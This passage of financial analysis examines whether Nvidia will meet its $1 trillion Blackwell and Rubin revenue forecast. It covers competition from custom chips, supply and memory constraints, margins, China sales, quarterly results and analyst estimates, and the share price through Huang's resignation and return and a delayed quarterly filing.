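OpenAI and Anthropic clearly don't intend to depend on Nvidia alone. In October 2025, OpenAI announced plans for 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs and 10 gigawatts of custom chips designed with Broadcom. By August 2026, its existing and planned commitments to Nvidia came to about 12 gigawatts, so Nvidia would supply about 43% of the total if OpenAI carried out all three plans. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to one million of Google's TPUs. These plans can change, so they are weaker evidence of how the laboratories will divide their orders than sales would be.

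AMD also had to make a concession to win its order, granting OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing as OpenAI installs the chips and meets other targets.

Huang replied to Arya that many custom chips only handle inference for one cloud or one service, while Nvidia's systems can prepare data, train models and run them in any cloud. He had "100% confidence" that the laboratories would use Nvidia for "a lot of their computing", which could be true even if Nvidia's share fell. He could also have objected that OpenAI was comparing its chip with Blackwell in the month that Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin.

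Nvidia is better protected among smaller customers. Much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and few ordinary companies have the engineers to adapt that software to another chip. Kress said that customers outside the hyperscalers had no interest in designing chips. But neoclouds rent some of their capacity to hyperscalers, which do design their own chips.

### Is Nvidia losing share?

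Hyperscalers have the most experience with custom chips, so a loss of market share should appear first in Nvidia's sales to them. Over the year to October 2026, those sales grew much more slowly than sales to other data center customers. Custom chips could have taken part of the hyperscalers' growth, or neoclouds could have grown faster because they started from a smaller base.

The latest quarter was more favorable to Nvidia. In August, Kress expected customers other than hyperscalers to provide most of the growth, but hyperscale revenue rose 23% from the previous quarter and revenue from the others rose 18%, based on figures reported by secwatch.observer.

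Amazon's order for another 2 million GPUs also suggests that customers often buy custom chips in addition to Nvidia's, not just to replace them, as the investing app INDmoney noted in an article on the August results. Nvidia expects the first stage of OpenAI's Ohio campus to hold about 1.5 million GPUs. At $40 billion per gigawatt, each would cost about $113,000, including networking and other equipment. Amazon's order would be worth about $225 billion at that price, but the true figure could be quite different because the order covers several generations of chips.

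Nvidia's forecast assumes that it will not lose much market share. Kress expected capital expenditure by the five largest hyperscalers to grow by just over 60% in 2027, and Nvidia now expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028. If both forecasts are right, Nvidia's sales will grow faster than its largest customers' capital spending. Some of the difference will come from higher prices and other customers, so Nvidia's share of the hyperscalers' spending could still fall.

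### Groq and competition in inference

Nvidia faces the most competition in inference. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work closely together, which suits Nvidia's connected systems. Inference can often run on smaller groups of chips, and a company that serves the same model to millions of users can design a chip for that one job. Reuters reported in March that Nvidia's GPUs faced greater competition in inference from central processing units (CPUs) and custom processors built by companies such as Google. It described the Groq-based system as part of Huang's effort to strengthen Nvidia's position in inference.

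The system divides the work because inference has two steps that need different things from a chip. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of calculation. In the second, called decode, it generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip must read much of the model again, so memory speed matters more than calculation speed. Rubin chips handle the prefill. Groq's chips are good at decoding because they keep data in very fast memory on the chip itself.

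By August, Nvidia had the Groq system in full production. Kress said it generated nearly four times as many tokens per second as the next best alternative on a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis. Nvidia planned to ship it in volume to early customers that quarter, starting with the neocloud Nebius.

But the Groq system helps Nvidia against only part of its competition. Huang said it would process less work in total and cost more per token, so it suited services that could charge extra for fast replies. He expected "the vast majority" of data centers to use Vera Rubin alone. Google and Amazon design their own chips largely to make inference cheaper, and Nvidia has to rely on Vera Rubin to compete with them on cost. Kress said Vera Rubin could cut the cost per token to one thirty-fifth of Grace Blackwell Ultra's. That is Nvidia's own claim and compares two Nvidia systems, so it reveals little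 about how either compares with Google's TPU.

Nvidia is responding to competition from CPUs by selling its own. In August it saw about $20 billion of demand for its server CPUs and expected revenue from them to more than double in fiscal 2028.

None of this shows how much of the inference market Nvidia has. C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald told Huang in August that investors were very focused on that share, but Huang gave no figure. Blackwood (2026) noted in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia doesn't report training and inference revenue separately. Investors therefore can't tell from its accounts whether it is losing inference business while training revenue grows.

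### What limits supply

An AI system needs several scarce inputs, and a shortage of any one can delay the whole system. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors. Advanced packaging then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which must sit very close to it to supply data fast enough. The package rests on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the system. The customer also needs a building and electricity before it can use the system.

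In August Nvidia said limited supply would hold its fiscal 2028 growth to 70%, although demand was growing by 100%. It could therefore meet 85% of demand (1.7 divided by 2). INDmoney cited a report that put that share at about 70%, which appears to confuse growth with the level of sales.

Nvidia raised its fiscal 2028 growth forecast to 75% in November, citing higher demand and more support from its suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If Nvidia meets its guidance for the January quarter, fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion. Each additional five points of growth in fiscal 2028 will then add about $21 billion in revenue, and growth of 100% instead of 75% would add about $106 billion.

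On a call in August, James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang to rank the shortages. Huang did not rank them and said "our entire supply chain is challenged". He had said earlier in the call that customers often had to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead.

Electricity may limit Nvidia's revenue less than it limits the number of data centers. A customer that switches from Blackwell, at $25 billion per gigawatt, to Vera Rubin, at $40 billion, can spend 60% more without using more power. At those rates, Nvidia's fiscal 2027 data center revenue of about $393 billion would buy almost 16 gigawatts of Blackwell. Revenue 75% higher, at $688 billion, would buy about 17 gigawatts of Vera Rubin.

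The actual increase in power would probably be larger, because Nvidia will sell both generations in both years. Huang's earlier figure of $30 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell would also lower the first total to about 13 gigawatts. Even so, power would not need to grow nearly as fast as revenue, so components such as memory and packaging are at least as likely as electricity to limit Nvidia's sales.

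A shortage of Nvidia systems can also push customers toward rivals. But AMD, Google and Amazon depend on TSMC, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory too. Nvidia secures its own production by reserving supply early, which may leave less for competitors.

New factories will help mostly after the period covered by the $1 trillion forecast. Nvidia announced on 17 November that Taiwan's Kinsus would expand its substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Kinsus expects to begin production in the second half of 2027 and aims to have the extra capacity ready in the third quarter of 2028. The packaging companies Amkor and SPIL are expanding too. In 2027, Nvidia will depend more on higher output from existing factories.

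### $390 billion of supply commitments

Nvidia's supply commitments more than tripled in six months, from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Quarterly revenue rose by 42% over the same period. INDmoney reported that the July increase came mainly from memory and manufacturing. According to Kerravala, some of the agreements run to the end of the decade.

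These commitments make the forecast of 75% growth more credible, because Nvidia has already promised to pay for many of the parts it would need. Kress said in August that the largest amounts fell in the first three years and that the commitments gave the company confidence in its growth.

The commitments are also large compared with what Nvidia needs. If fiscal 2028 revenue reaches $741 billion at a gross margin of 72.5%, production will cost about $204 billion. The commitments would cover almost two years of production at that rate and could support about $1.4 trillion of sales at the same margin. These estimates are approximate because some of the money may reserve factory capacity instead of buying parts. Nvidia is evidently planning for strong demand after 2027.

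If that demand does not come, the commitments could become expensive. Suppose annual revenue fell by a third, from $741 billion to about $494 billion. Production would then cost about $136 billion, and Nvidia would no longer need $68 billion of its planned purchases. It could delay or renegotiate some of them and use some of the parts later. But memory prices would probably be falling too, so parts bought at peak prices would lose value.

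Nvidia could afford a loss of this size, having reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the October quarter. The danger to shareholders is that the write-offs would come just as sales and profits were falling, when Nvidia might also have to pay some of its guarantees to data center builders. Supply commitments protect Nvidia against parts shortages but make its profits more sensitive to a fall in demand.

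### Memory costs and gross margins

In November 2025, Kress warned that input costs were rising but said Nvidia was "working to hold gross margins in the mid-seventies" in fiscal 2027, according to a call summary reposted by Climateer Invest (2025). Nvidia kept them there for three quarters. In August 2026, Kress said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go "even higher into next year".

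She forecast a margin of 74% for the October quarter, which S&P Global (2026) reported was below analysts' expectations. She expected it to fall to 71–72% in the January quarter, then rise to 72–73% in fiscal 2028, once price increases took effect in the first quarter of that year. The October margin was 74.9%, above her forecast, but in November Nvidia still forecast 71–72% for the January quarter.

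The table shows the effect on gross profit, using the middle of Nvidia's guidance for the January quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| To July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% | $72.2 billion |
| To October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.9% | $86.8 billion |
| To January 2027, guidance | $130 billion | 71.5% | $93.0 billion |
| To January 2027, at October's margin | $130 billion | 74.9% | $97.4 billion |

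The full decline of 3.4 points would cost Nvidia about $4.4 billion. A three-point decline would cost $3.9 billion, or about $3.2 billion after tax at 17%, which is about 13 cents a share. Adjusted earnings in the October quarter were $2.68 a share. Gross profit would still rise by about $6 billion from the previous quarter because revenue is growing faster than the margin is falling.

Nvidia could earn the same profit on each system even with the lower margin forecast for fiscal 2028. Suppose a system sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a margin of 75%. If memory raises the cost to $28.50 and the price stays the same, Nvidia earns $3.50 less on each system and the margin falls to 71.5%, the middle of the January guidance. If Nvidia then raises the price to $103.50, it earns $75 again, but the margin is only 72.5%, the middle of the range Kress gave for fiscal 2028.

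The forecast is thus consistent with Nvidia passing on its extra costs without adding a markup. If memory prices keep rising as Kress expects, Nvidia will have to raise its own prices more to reach the same margin. At a cost of $30, for example, it would have to charge about $109.

Kress argued that memory is scarce because of the same AI demand that drives Nvidia's growth. This is a good explanation of the shortage, since memory makers couldn't charge so much if data centers were buying less. But it doesn't guarantee that Nvidia can keep raising its own prices. The shortage helps Nvidia do so, and rivals also have to pay more for memory, but each increase in Nvidia's prices makes custom chips more attractive to customers that can design them.

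If Nvidia's margin recovers to 72% or 73% in the first half of 2027 and sales keep growing, expensive memory was probably the main problem. If Nvidia instead has to cancel price increases to keep customers, competition is affecting profits sooner than its sales figures suggest.

### Why guidance leaves out China

Nvidia still needs US export licenses and China's permission to sell AI chips there. In November 2025 Kress said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition from other suppliers in China. Nvidia did ship older Hopper-generation H200 chips to customers based in China under US licenses in the quarter to July 2026, but they brought in less than 1% of data center revenue, or under $890 million.

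Nvidia has already lost money by preparing for Chinese sales that did not happen. It recorded a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025 after the US government restricted exports of the H20, a chip designed for China. INDmoney reported that Nvidia recorded another $400 million in the first half of fiscal 2027 for excess H200 stock and purchase obligations.

Nvidia excludes data center compute sales to China from its guidance because it cannot predict what either government will allow. This makes the guidance more cautious, since any such sales would be extra revenue. They would add little to profits at first. Kress said the Hopper shipments lowered Nvidia's gross margin. Making more H200s could also leave fewer parts for newer chips while memory and packaging are scarce.

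Even with China left out, Nvidia's guidance could include sales to the owners of data centers outside China where Chinese cloud companies use advanced chips. EconoTimes reported in November that draft US rules would limit these companies' access to the chips there. If the rules took effect, Nvidia might lose some of these sales, though other customers would probably buy the chips while the shortage lasted.

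## How has the forecast held up against later results?

Huang's forecast now looks too low. By late October 2026, with 14 months to go, Nvidia had earned roughly $450 billion to $480 billion of the $1 trillion, and on its current guidance it would earn the rest by about October 2027. Nvidia expects revenue of about $741 billion in fiscal 2028 alone, 63% more than the $456 billion that analysts were expecting for 2027 when Huang spoke. Most of that growth has yet to happen and would require sales to rise about 18% every quarter.

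### Three quarters of results

Nvidia beat both its own guidance and analysts' estimates in each of the first three quarters of fiscal 2027. The table's consensus figures are for data center revenue and come from Otto for the first two quarters and *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) for the third.

| Quarter | Revenue | Data center revenue | Data center consensus beforehand | Revenue guidance for the next quarter |
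|---|---|---|---|---|
| To April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $75.2 billion | $72.8 billion | $91 billion, ±2% |
| To July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | $85.7 billion | $108 billion, ±2% |
| To October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | $101.9 billion | $130 billion, ±3% |

Analysts had expected total revenue of $92.2 billion in the July quarter and $109.1 billion in the October quarter. The margin by which revenue beat Nvidia's guidance seemed to grow, from 4.6% in the April quarter to 5.7% in July and 7.2% in October.

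China accounts for much of the last increase. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of older Hopper products there under US licenses in the October quarter, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the November call. Nvidia's guidance had excluded such sales. Without them, revenue was 5% above guidance, which is normal for Nvidia. By November, the company had stopped shipping these products to China.

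The July quarter was also more mixed than the total suggests. *Nvidia postQ* (Kyal, 2026) reported that hyperscale revenue was 11.7% above consensus, while revenue from all other data center customers was 4.1% below. Nvidia had been presenting those other customers as its protection against a cut in hyperscalers' budgets.

The $130 billion guidance for the January quarter also needs adjusting. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), which reprints the company's announcement, notes that the quarter includes an extra week, so it has 14 weeks instead of 13. At $130 billion, revenue would rise 12% from the previous quarter but only 4% per week, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. If Nvidia beat this guidance by 5%, as it usually does, weekly revenue would rise about 9%, still half the growth of the three previous quarters.

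### Did Nvidia stand by the $1 trillion?

On 20 May, Kress repeated the forecast, saying she had "full confidence" in $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue "from 2025 through calendar 2027", according to the transcript in FactSet's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Her wording made clear that the figure meant revenue rather than orders and that it included 2025. Reports in March had been confused on both points.

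James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked on the same call what could add to the $1 trillion. Huang first cited a larger share of the computing used by the leading AI laboratories. Much of that revenue would come from Blackwell and Rubin, so he was in effect predicting that Nvidia would exceed the forecast itself. He put stand-alone Vera processors second and Groq-based systems third. Nvidia expected nearly $20 billion of revenue from stand-alone processors that fiscal year.

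He was much less optimistic about Groq than Nvidia had been in March. He now expected it to be "a niche product for some time to come" and put its current share at "a lot less than 20%". Nvidia had said Groq could add 25%, but little of that is now likely to arrive by the end of 2027.

Neither Kress nor Huang mentioned the $1 trillion on Nvidia's August earnings call. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein raised it, estimating that the company's new growth forecast implied about $200 billion more than the earlier total. Huang neither confirmed nor corrected the estimate, but replied that growth would be "a lot higher" without supply limits, according to *Q2 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Rasgon's estimate is about right if it includes all data center products, some of which Huang had left out of the March forecast.

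AlphaSense's summary of the November call gives a growth forecast for fiscal 2028 but no three-year total. Nvidia seems to have replaced the $1 trillion forecast with the annual one, without formally raising or withdrawing the original. The change helps investors, who can compare a growth rate for one fiscal year directly with analysts' estimates without first working out what Nvidia had already sold.

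### From 44% to 70% to 75%

On 26 August, Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, the first time Nvidia had given guidance for a full year ahead. Analysts had expected 44%, according to Visible Alpha. Gerut put the consensus revenue estimate at roughly $570 billion and Nvidia's new forecast at $690 billion to $700 billion.

The August guidance was a far bigger surprise than the March forecast. It exceeded analysts' estimates by more than 20% for a single year, whereas the $1 trillion had exceeded them by about 6% over two years. Otto told Gerut that the guidance "blew away expectations", and Morningstar, whose own estimate had also been about $570 billion, called it "stunning".

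Huang said he gave a forecast so far ahead because customers, shareholders and suppliers were all committing large resources, and he wanted them to have the same information. He had already given suppliers the figures. A public forecast also helps Nvidia, since a memory maker or packaging company is more likely to build a factory if it believes Nvidia will need the output. This gives Nvidia a reason to sound confident, although its supply commitments would make a mistake expensive.

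Morningstar thought the forecast of 70% revenue growth in fiscal 2028 might be conservative if suppliers expanded faster than expected. Nvidia raised the forecast to 75% in November. Wheatley reported that investors had wondered before the call whether the company would abandon the forecast after Huang's resignation. On 1 December, with Huang back as chief executive, Kress repeated the 75% forecast. She said that plans were "completely still intact" and that demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026).

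The increase was larger than five percentage points suggests because the base had also risen. Gerut's range implies that fiscal 2027 revenue looked likely to be about $409 billion in August, and by November the figure was about $424 billion. At 70% growth, the higher base alone adds about $25 billion to fiscal 2028 revenue, more than the $21 billion from the extra five points.

### What 75% growth would mean

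Nvidia has reported $293.6 billion of revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027. Adding the $130 billion of guidance for the fourth gives $423.6 billion, nearly double the $215.9 billion of fiscal 2026. Growth of 75% would then bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $741 billion. (The 3% margin on the January guidance moves that result by about $7 billion either way.)

| Estimate of fiscal 2028 revenue | Amount | Nvidia's current guidance is higher by |
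|---|---|---|
| Consensus in March 2026 | $456 billion | $285 billion, or 63% |
| Consensus before the August results | about $570 billion | $171 billion, or 30% |
| Nvidia's guidance in August | about $695 billion | $46 billion, or 7% |
| Nvidia's guidance since November | about $741 billion | |

Like the analysts, Huang aimed too low. His $1 trillion forecast left about $469 billion for 2027, assuming 2026 matched the consensus. If data centers keep their current 93% share of revenue, they will bring in about $688 billion in fiscal 2028, which covers roughly the same period.

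Some estimates that looked extreme in March now look reasonable. Simon Leopold of Raymond James thought data center revenue for 2025 to 2027 could approach $1.3 trillion, when most of his colleagues expected less than $1 trillion. Nvidia's guidance now implies about $1.27 trillion over the three financial years.

But the guidance will be hard to meet. The January quarter would bring in about $121 billion if it had the usual 13 weeks. To reach $741 billion, revenue has to grow by about 18% in each of the next four quarters, ending at more than $230 billion in the quarter to January 2028, twice the revenue of the October 2026 quarter. Nvidia has grown by 18% to 20% in each of the last three quarters, so it has to keep up that pace on a much larger base. The $1 trillion forecast had required growth of only about 9% a quarter.

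Growth would still slow, as feared in March, from 96% in fiscal 2027 to 75% in fiscal 2028. But the slowdown would be smaller than analysts expected then, when they forecast data center growth of roughly 26% in 2027.

### How analysts revised their estimates

Analysts raised their estimates mainly after Nvidia reported results. Their average estimate of fiscal 2027 data center revenue rose from $343.4 billion in mid-May to $368.8 billion on 24 August, according to Otto. That $25 billion increase, which followed the May results, was almost four times the increase in the two months after Huang's forecast. Nvidia's reported revenue and guidance now point to about $393 billion, some $24 billion above the August estimate.

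Analysts' consensus for fiscal 2028 rose by about a quarter, from $456 billion to $570 billion, before Nvidia gave any guidance for that year. By then analysts had moved well past the March forecast, but in August their consensus was still more than $100 billion below the company's outlook.

Analysts also stayed cautious about individual quarters. Visible Alpha's consensus for the October quarter was $105.4 billion before the August results. By November they expected $109.1 billion, only 1% more than Nvidia's guidance, although the company had beaten its guidance by around 5% in each of the two previous quarters. They expected $125.1 billion for the January quarter, about $5 billion less than Nvidia went on to forecast.

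Analysts also raised their earnings estimates too little. Zacks' figures in the spring implied about $8 a share for fiscal 2027. Nvidia has reported adjusted earnings of $6.77 a share for the first three quarters, and its guidance for revenue, margins, costs and tax in the January quarter implies about $2.80 more, for a total of nearly $9.60. The real gap is probably wider because Nvidia began deducting share-based pay from its adjusted earnings this year.

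Revenue of $741 billion in fiscal 2028, at a gross margin of 72.5%, would produce about $537 billion of gross profit. If operating expenses rose by half to $54 billion and Nvidia paid 17% in tax, it would earn about $16.60 a share. C.J. Muse's figure of $15 for calendar 2027 would then have been too low, even though in March it required far more revenue than Huang had forecast.

Revisions of this size affect price targets much more than the March forecast did. At Stifel's March multiple of 25, earnings of $16.60 would support a target of $415, though an analyst who doubted the earnings could last would use a lower multiple.

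### The running total

Measuring progress toward $1 trillion requires adding up Nvidia's sales of Blackwell and Rubin products since the start of 2025. The company doesn't report these separately each quarter, so the table starts with all data center revenue. *Nvidia doubles quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives the figure for April 2025, and Nvidia (2025) gives the one for October 2025. The figures for July 2025 and January 2026 are calculated backward from later growth rates.

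| Quarter | Data center revenue | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| To April 2025 | $39.1 billion | $39 billion |
| To July 2025 | $41.0 billion | $80 billion |
| To October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $131 billion |
| To January 2026 | $62.1 billion | $193 billion |
| To April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $269 billion |
| To July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $358 billion |
| To October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $465 billion |
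| To January 2027 (guidance) | about $121 billion | about $586 billion |

The next step is to subtract Hopper sales. VectorShift put Hopper revenue at about $2 billion in the October 2025 quarter, and it was probably larger in early 2025, when Blackwell was still replacing Hopper. If Hopper sales came to $15 billion over fiscal 2026, the middle of the range used earlier, subtracting them and the roughly $3 billion in sales to China in the two latest quarters lowers the total to October 2026 from $465 billion to about $447 billion.

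Starting from Kress's own count gives a higher total of about $481 billion. This is her $150 billion for the period to late October 2025, plus data center revenue since then, minus the sales to China. Her count started a few weeks earlier and may also have included products that Nvidia had shipped but not yet recorded as revenue.

Analysts' estimates don't help to choose between the two. Otto reported an average of $86.4 billion for Blackwell revenue in fiscal 2026, far below Kress's figure for most of the same year. For the July 2026 quarter alone, analysts' estimates of Blackwell revenue ranged from $6.3 billion to $76.3 billion. Only 11 analysts estimated it separately, compared with 30 for data center revenue as a whole, and some evidently counted only some of the Blackwell products.

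Nvidia therefore had between $519 billion and $553 billion left to earn after October 2026. If it meets its guidance for the January quarter, $398 billion to $432 billion will remain, or about 60% of the data center revenue it forecasts for fiscal 2028.

Rubin's early sales make this more likely. Kress had expected Rubin to provide about 20% of data center revenue in the October quarter, its first on sale. It brought in nearly $20 billion, or just under 19%. The share was slightly lower than expected only because total revenue was higher than expected.

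### What could still make the forecast fail

Nvidia would fall slightly short of its $1 trillion forecast if sales stopped growing. Its data center business brought in about $8.1 billion a week in the October quarter, excluding Hopper sales to China. At that rate, it would bring in another $500 billion by the end of December 2027, for a total of $947 billion to $981 billion. To reach $1 trillion, its weekly average needs to be 4% to 11% above the October quarter's, and guidance for the January quarter is already about 7% above it.

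The forecast has a comfortable margin if Nvidia meets its guidance for fiscal 2028. On the lower of the two counts, data center revenue excluding Hopper would reach about $1.18 trillion by the end of December 2027. (This leaves out the last month of the financial year, which falls in January 2028 and could bring in more than $70 billion.)

That $1.18 trillion includes products Huang excluded from his total. By Kress's forecasts, stand-alone processors could bring in about $60 billion over fiscal 2027 and 2028, and subtracting them leaves $1.12 trillion. Huang also excluded Rubin Ultra, which would have to bring in about $120 billion by the end of 2027, six times what Rubin earned in its first quarter, for the total to fall below $1 trillion.

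A long interruption in supply would be more serious. If 18% quarterly growth continues, Nvidia's data center revenue will be about $184 billion from August to October 2027, roughly the entire amount by which projected sales exceed $1 trillion before any exclusions. Losing a quarter's production at a supplier such as TSMC could therefore delay the $1 trillion until 2028, even if customers were still waiting for their systems.

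Demand would have to weaken a great deal for the total to miss $1 trillion. Growth in fiscal 2028 could fall from 75% to about 20%, or to just under 40% excluding stand-alone processors, and the total would still reach that level. Even the 44% growth that analysts expected before August would have been enough.

A collapse in orders from the AI laboratories that Nvidia supports financially could cause a fall of that size. If no other customers replaced those orders, growth would now drop to 31%, and the result would depend on whether stand-alone processors counted. Such a drop is unlikely while other customers are waiting for chips. Nvidia said in November that rental prices for several generations of its GPUs were still rising and that the cloud companies' backlog was $2.5 trillion, up from $2 trillion three months earlier.

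The new US export controls are harder to assess. Nvidia was still studying them when it gave its November guidance, which already excluded data center chips for China. The controls would threaten the $1 trillion forecast only if they also stopped large sales in other countries and Nvidia could not sell those systems to other buyers.

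## How has the market valued Nvidia since the forecast?

Nvidia's shares closed at about $139 on 4 December 2026, 24% below their price on the day of the $1 trillion forecast. Over the same period, the company's expected earnings for 2027 rose by more than half. Its market value passed $5 trillion again in April and reached almost $5.9 trillion in October, then fell to about $3.3 trillion. Investors already doubted that Nvidia's profits would last, and a crisis over its leadership and internal controls gave them new reasons to sell.

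### From April to the October peak

Nvidia closed at $208.27 on 24 April, its first record close since it became the first $5 trillion company in October 2025. Financial News' *Nvidia Hits Record High Again, Reclaims $5 Trillion Market Cap* (2026) put its value at $5.061 trillion and linked the day's 4.3% rise to surprisingly good results from the chipmaker Intel. The shares soon reached $216.61, then fell because of concern about OpenAI's user growth, according to FX Leaders' *Nvidia Hits New Record High, Surpasses $5.3 Trillion Market Value*.

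In mid-May, a week before Nvidia's results, the shares traded at about $226. The results brought no lasting gain, and the shares dropped to roughly $191 in late July, a figure calculated from the 25% rise from that low that 정 (2026) reported in *엔비디아, 3.8%만 더 오르면 시총 6조달러 돌파*. In August, William Stein of Truist wrote that Nvidia had beaten estimates and raised its outlook in several recent quarters, but investors had "shrugged it off" (quoted by WealthUp).

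In the month after the March forecast, a fund of US-listed chip stocks gained twice as much as Nvidia, and in August Axios still described Nvidia as trailing the sector. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley gave a likely reason: memory, storage, optical parts and CPUs had been in shorter supply than GPUs over the previous 12 months. Makers of scarce parts can raise prices quickly. Moore expected Rubin to turn investors' attention back to Nvidia.

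Nvidia's August results moved the shares much more than the March forecast had. The shares closed at $209.66 on 26 August, just before the results, and at first slipped in after-hours trading even though revenue and earnings beat estimates. They rose only after Kress forecast 70% revenue growth for fiscal 2028, and were up more than 7% the next day. That gain was worth about $350 billion, almost five times the gain on the day of the $1 trillion forecast, which had been a much smaller surprise.

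Chip shares fell sharply in mid-September. On 14 September Fortune described an "AI doomsday trade" in which chipmakers fell while hyperscalers rose. Investors would trade this way if they expected hyperscalers to spend less on chips, which would leave hyperscalers with more cash and chipmakers with less revenue. A general loss of faith in AI would probably have hurt both groups.

Nvidia's shares recovered within weeks. On 28 September the company added $150 billion to its share buyback program, the largest such authorization in history, and on 2 October the shares set their first record since May (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia hits its first record since May, within $300B of $6T*). They closed at $238.90 on 5 October and touched $243.37 the next day, which made the company worth $5.86 trillion (金融界, 2026, *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录*).

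The shares were then up 30% for the year. At their low on 30 March they had been down 11%, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). 정 reported that options prices in early October implied a 50% chance that Nvidia would be worth $6 trillion by the end of the month and a 67% chance by 18 December.

### Huang's resignation and return

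On 12 November Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Kress became interim chief executive and stayed on as finance chief, and Harvey Jones, a former chief executive of Synopsys, became chair. Nvidia made up about 7% of the S&P 500 (Barrett, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*), so anyone with a fund that tracks the index had a stake in the company.

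The shares fell more than 14% when trading opened that day, then recovered about half of the loss during the morning, according to Tangermann (2026), in *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*. They closed at $166.19, down 4.3%, according to AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns; shares briefly fall more than 14%* (2026), which took the price from Chinese media reports. (Tangermann's figures put the price at about $160 during the morning, so that close is plausible.)

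Most of the decline had come before the resignation. The shares had closed at about $174 the previous day, 27% below the record close of 5 October. Some of the fall reflected a wider sell-off in AI shares, and neocloud shares had also dropped sharply in October. Dan Ives of Wedbush called it a "dark day" but expected Nvidia to "navigate this turmoil".

Nvidia reported its October-quarter results on 17 November and raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%. The shares rose just over 2% after hours. They had lost more than 36% in a month (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). A small increase in a forecast should move the price less than the original forecast did, but the weak response also suggests demand was no longer investors' main worry.

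Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* that Jones ruled out Huang's return on 18 November and that the board reinstated him five days later. President Trump, Elon Musk, investors and a petition with 206,000 signatures had put pressure on the board, according to Almazora (2026) in *Back by popular demand*. The shares jumped more than 25%.

Nvidia's shares had fallen as low as $124.50 earlier in the month, according to *Nvidia-Aktie nach +20%* (2026). Even from that price, a 25% rise would add about $750 billion to Nvidia's value, ten times the gain on the day of the $1 trillion forecast.

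A jump of that size suggests investors thought Huang mattered a great deal to Nvidia's future profits. But Nvidia also said its board had consulted senior US government officials before reinstating him, so investors may have been reacting partly to a lower risk of conflict with the government, which Nvidia depends on for its export licenses.

After Huang returned, Kress went back to being only finance chief, and a committee of independent directors continued its investigation. Dow Jones' *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026) reported that Kathleen Brooks of the broker XTB thought new revelations could force Huang out again. Investors now have to consider that possibility without knowing who would replace him.

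### The delayed quarterly report

US companies must file a full quarterly report, called a 10-Q, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nvidia usually files it the day it announces results, but in November it postponed the filing. On 1 December Kress still expected to file on time. Three days later Nvidia missed the deadline and said it had found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, flaws serious enough that a significant error in its accounts could go unnoticed.

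Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, reported that Nvidia blamed senior managers for failing to report relationships as its policies required and for not setting "an appropriate tone at the top". Nvidia was also re-examining whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan had complied with US rules. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reported that the board's investigation now covers possible breaches of export controls and the conduct of a former head of sales. Nvidia planned to file the 10-Q within the five-day extension the rules allow.

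The shares fell 7.8% on 4 December, after a report that the filing would probably be late. Dow Jones reported that they fell a further 5.3% early on 7 December, to around $131.40, which implies a close of about $138.75 on 4 December. The delay may not have been the only cause, since *Nvidia nach Jensen Huangs Anhörung* (2026) also linked the selling to reports that OpenAI had missed its own revenue expectations.

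Analysts disagreed about how serious the weaknesses were. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson noted that Nvidia had not found a misstatement in its accounts, "which appears to remove the bigger risk", as quoted in MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote thought uncertainty about the accounts made the shares harder to value. Bernstein's analysts warned that investors might "shoot first and ask questions later".

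Luria's point is reassuring about the results published so far, but the reviews are not finished. Nvidia's audit committee had decided that investors should no longer rely on earlier assurances about the company's controls, including those from its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. MarketWatch cited press reports that the SEC is looking into Nvidia's accounting and that the Justice Department has subpoenaed the company in an investigation of chip smuggling to China.

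Something similar happened to Nvidia in 2006, when a review of stock option grants delayed its 10-Q by several weeks and the company had to correct its accounts for three financial years.

None of this lowers the $1 trillion forecast unless the reviews find that Nvidia improperly recorded revenue, or new export restrictions cut its sales. But the forecast depends on investors trusting Nvidia's managers, because outsiders cannot check the customer plans behind it.

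### How can the price fall while earnings rise?

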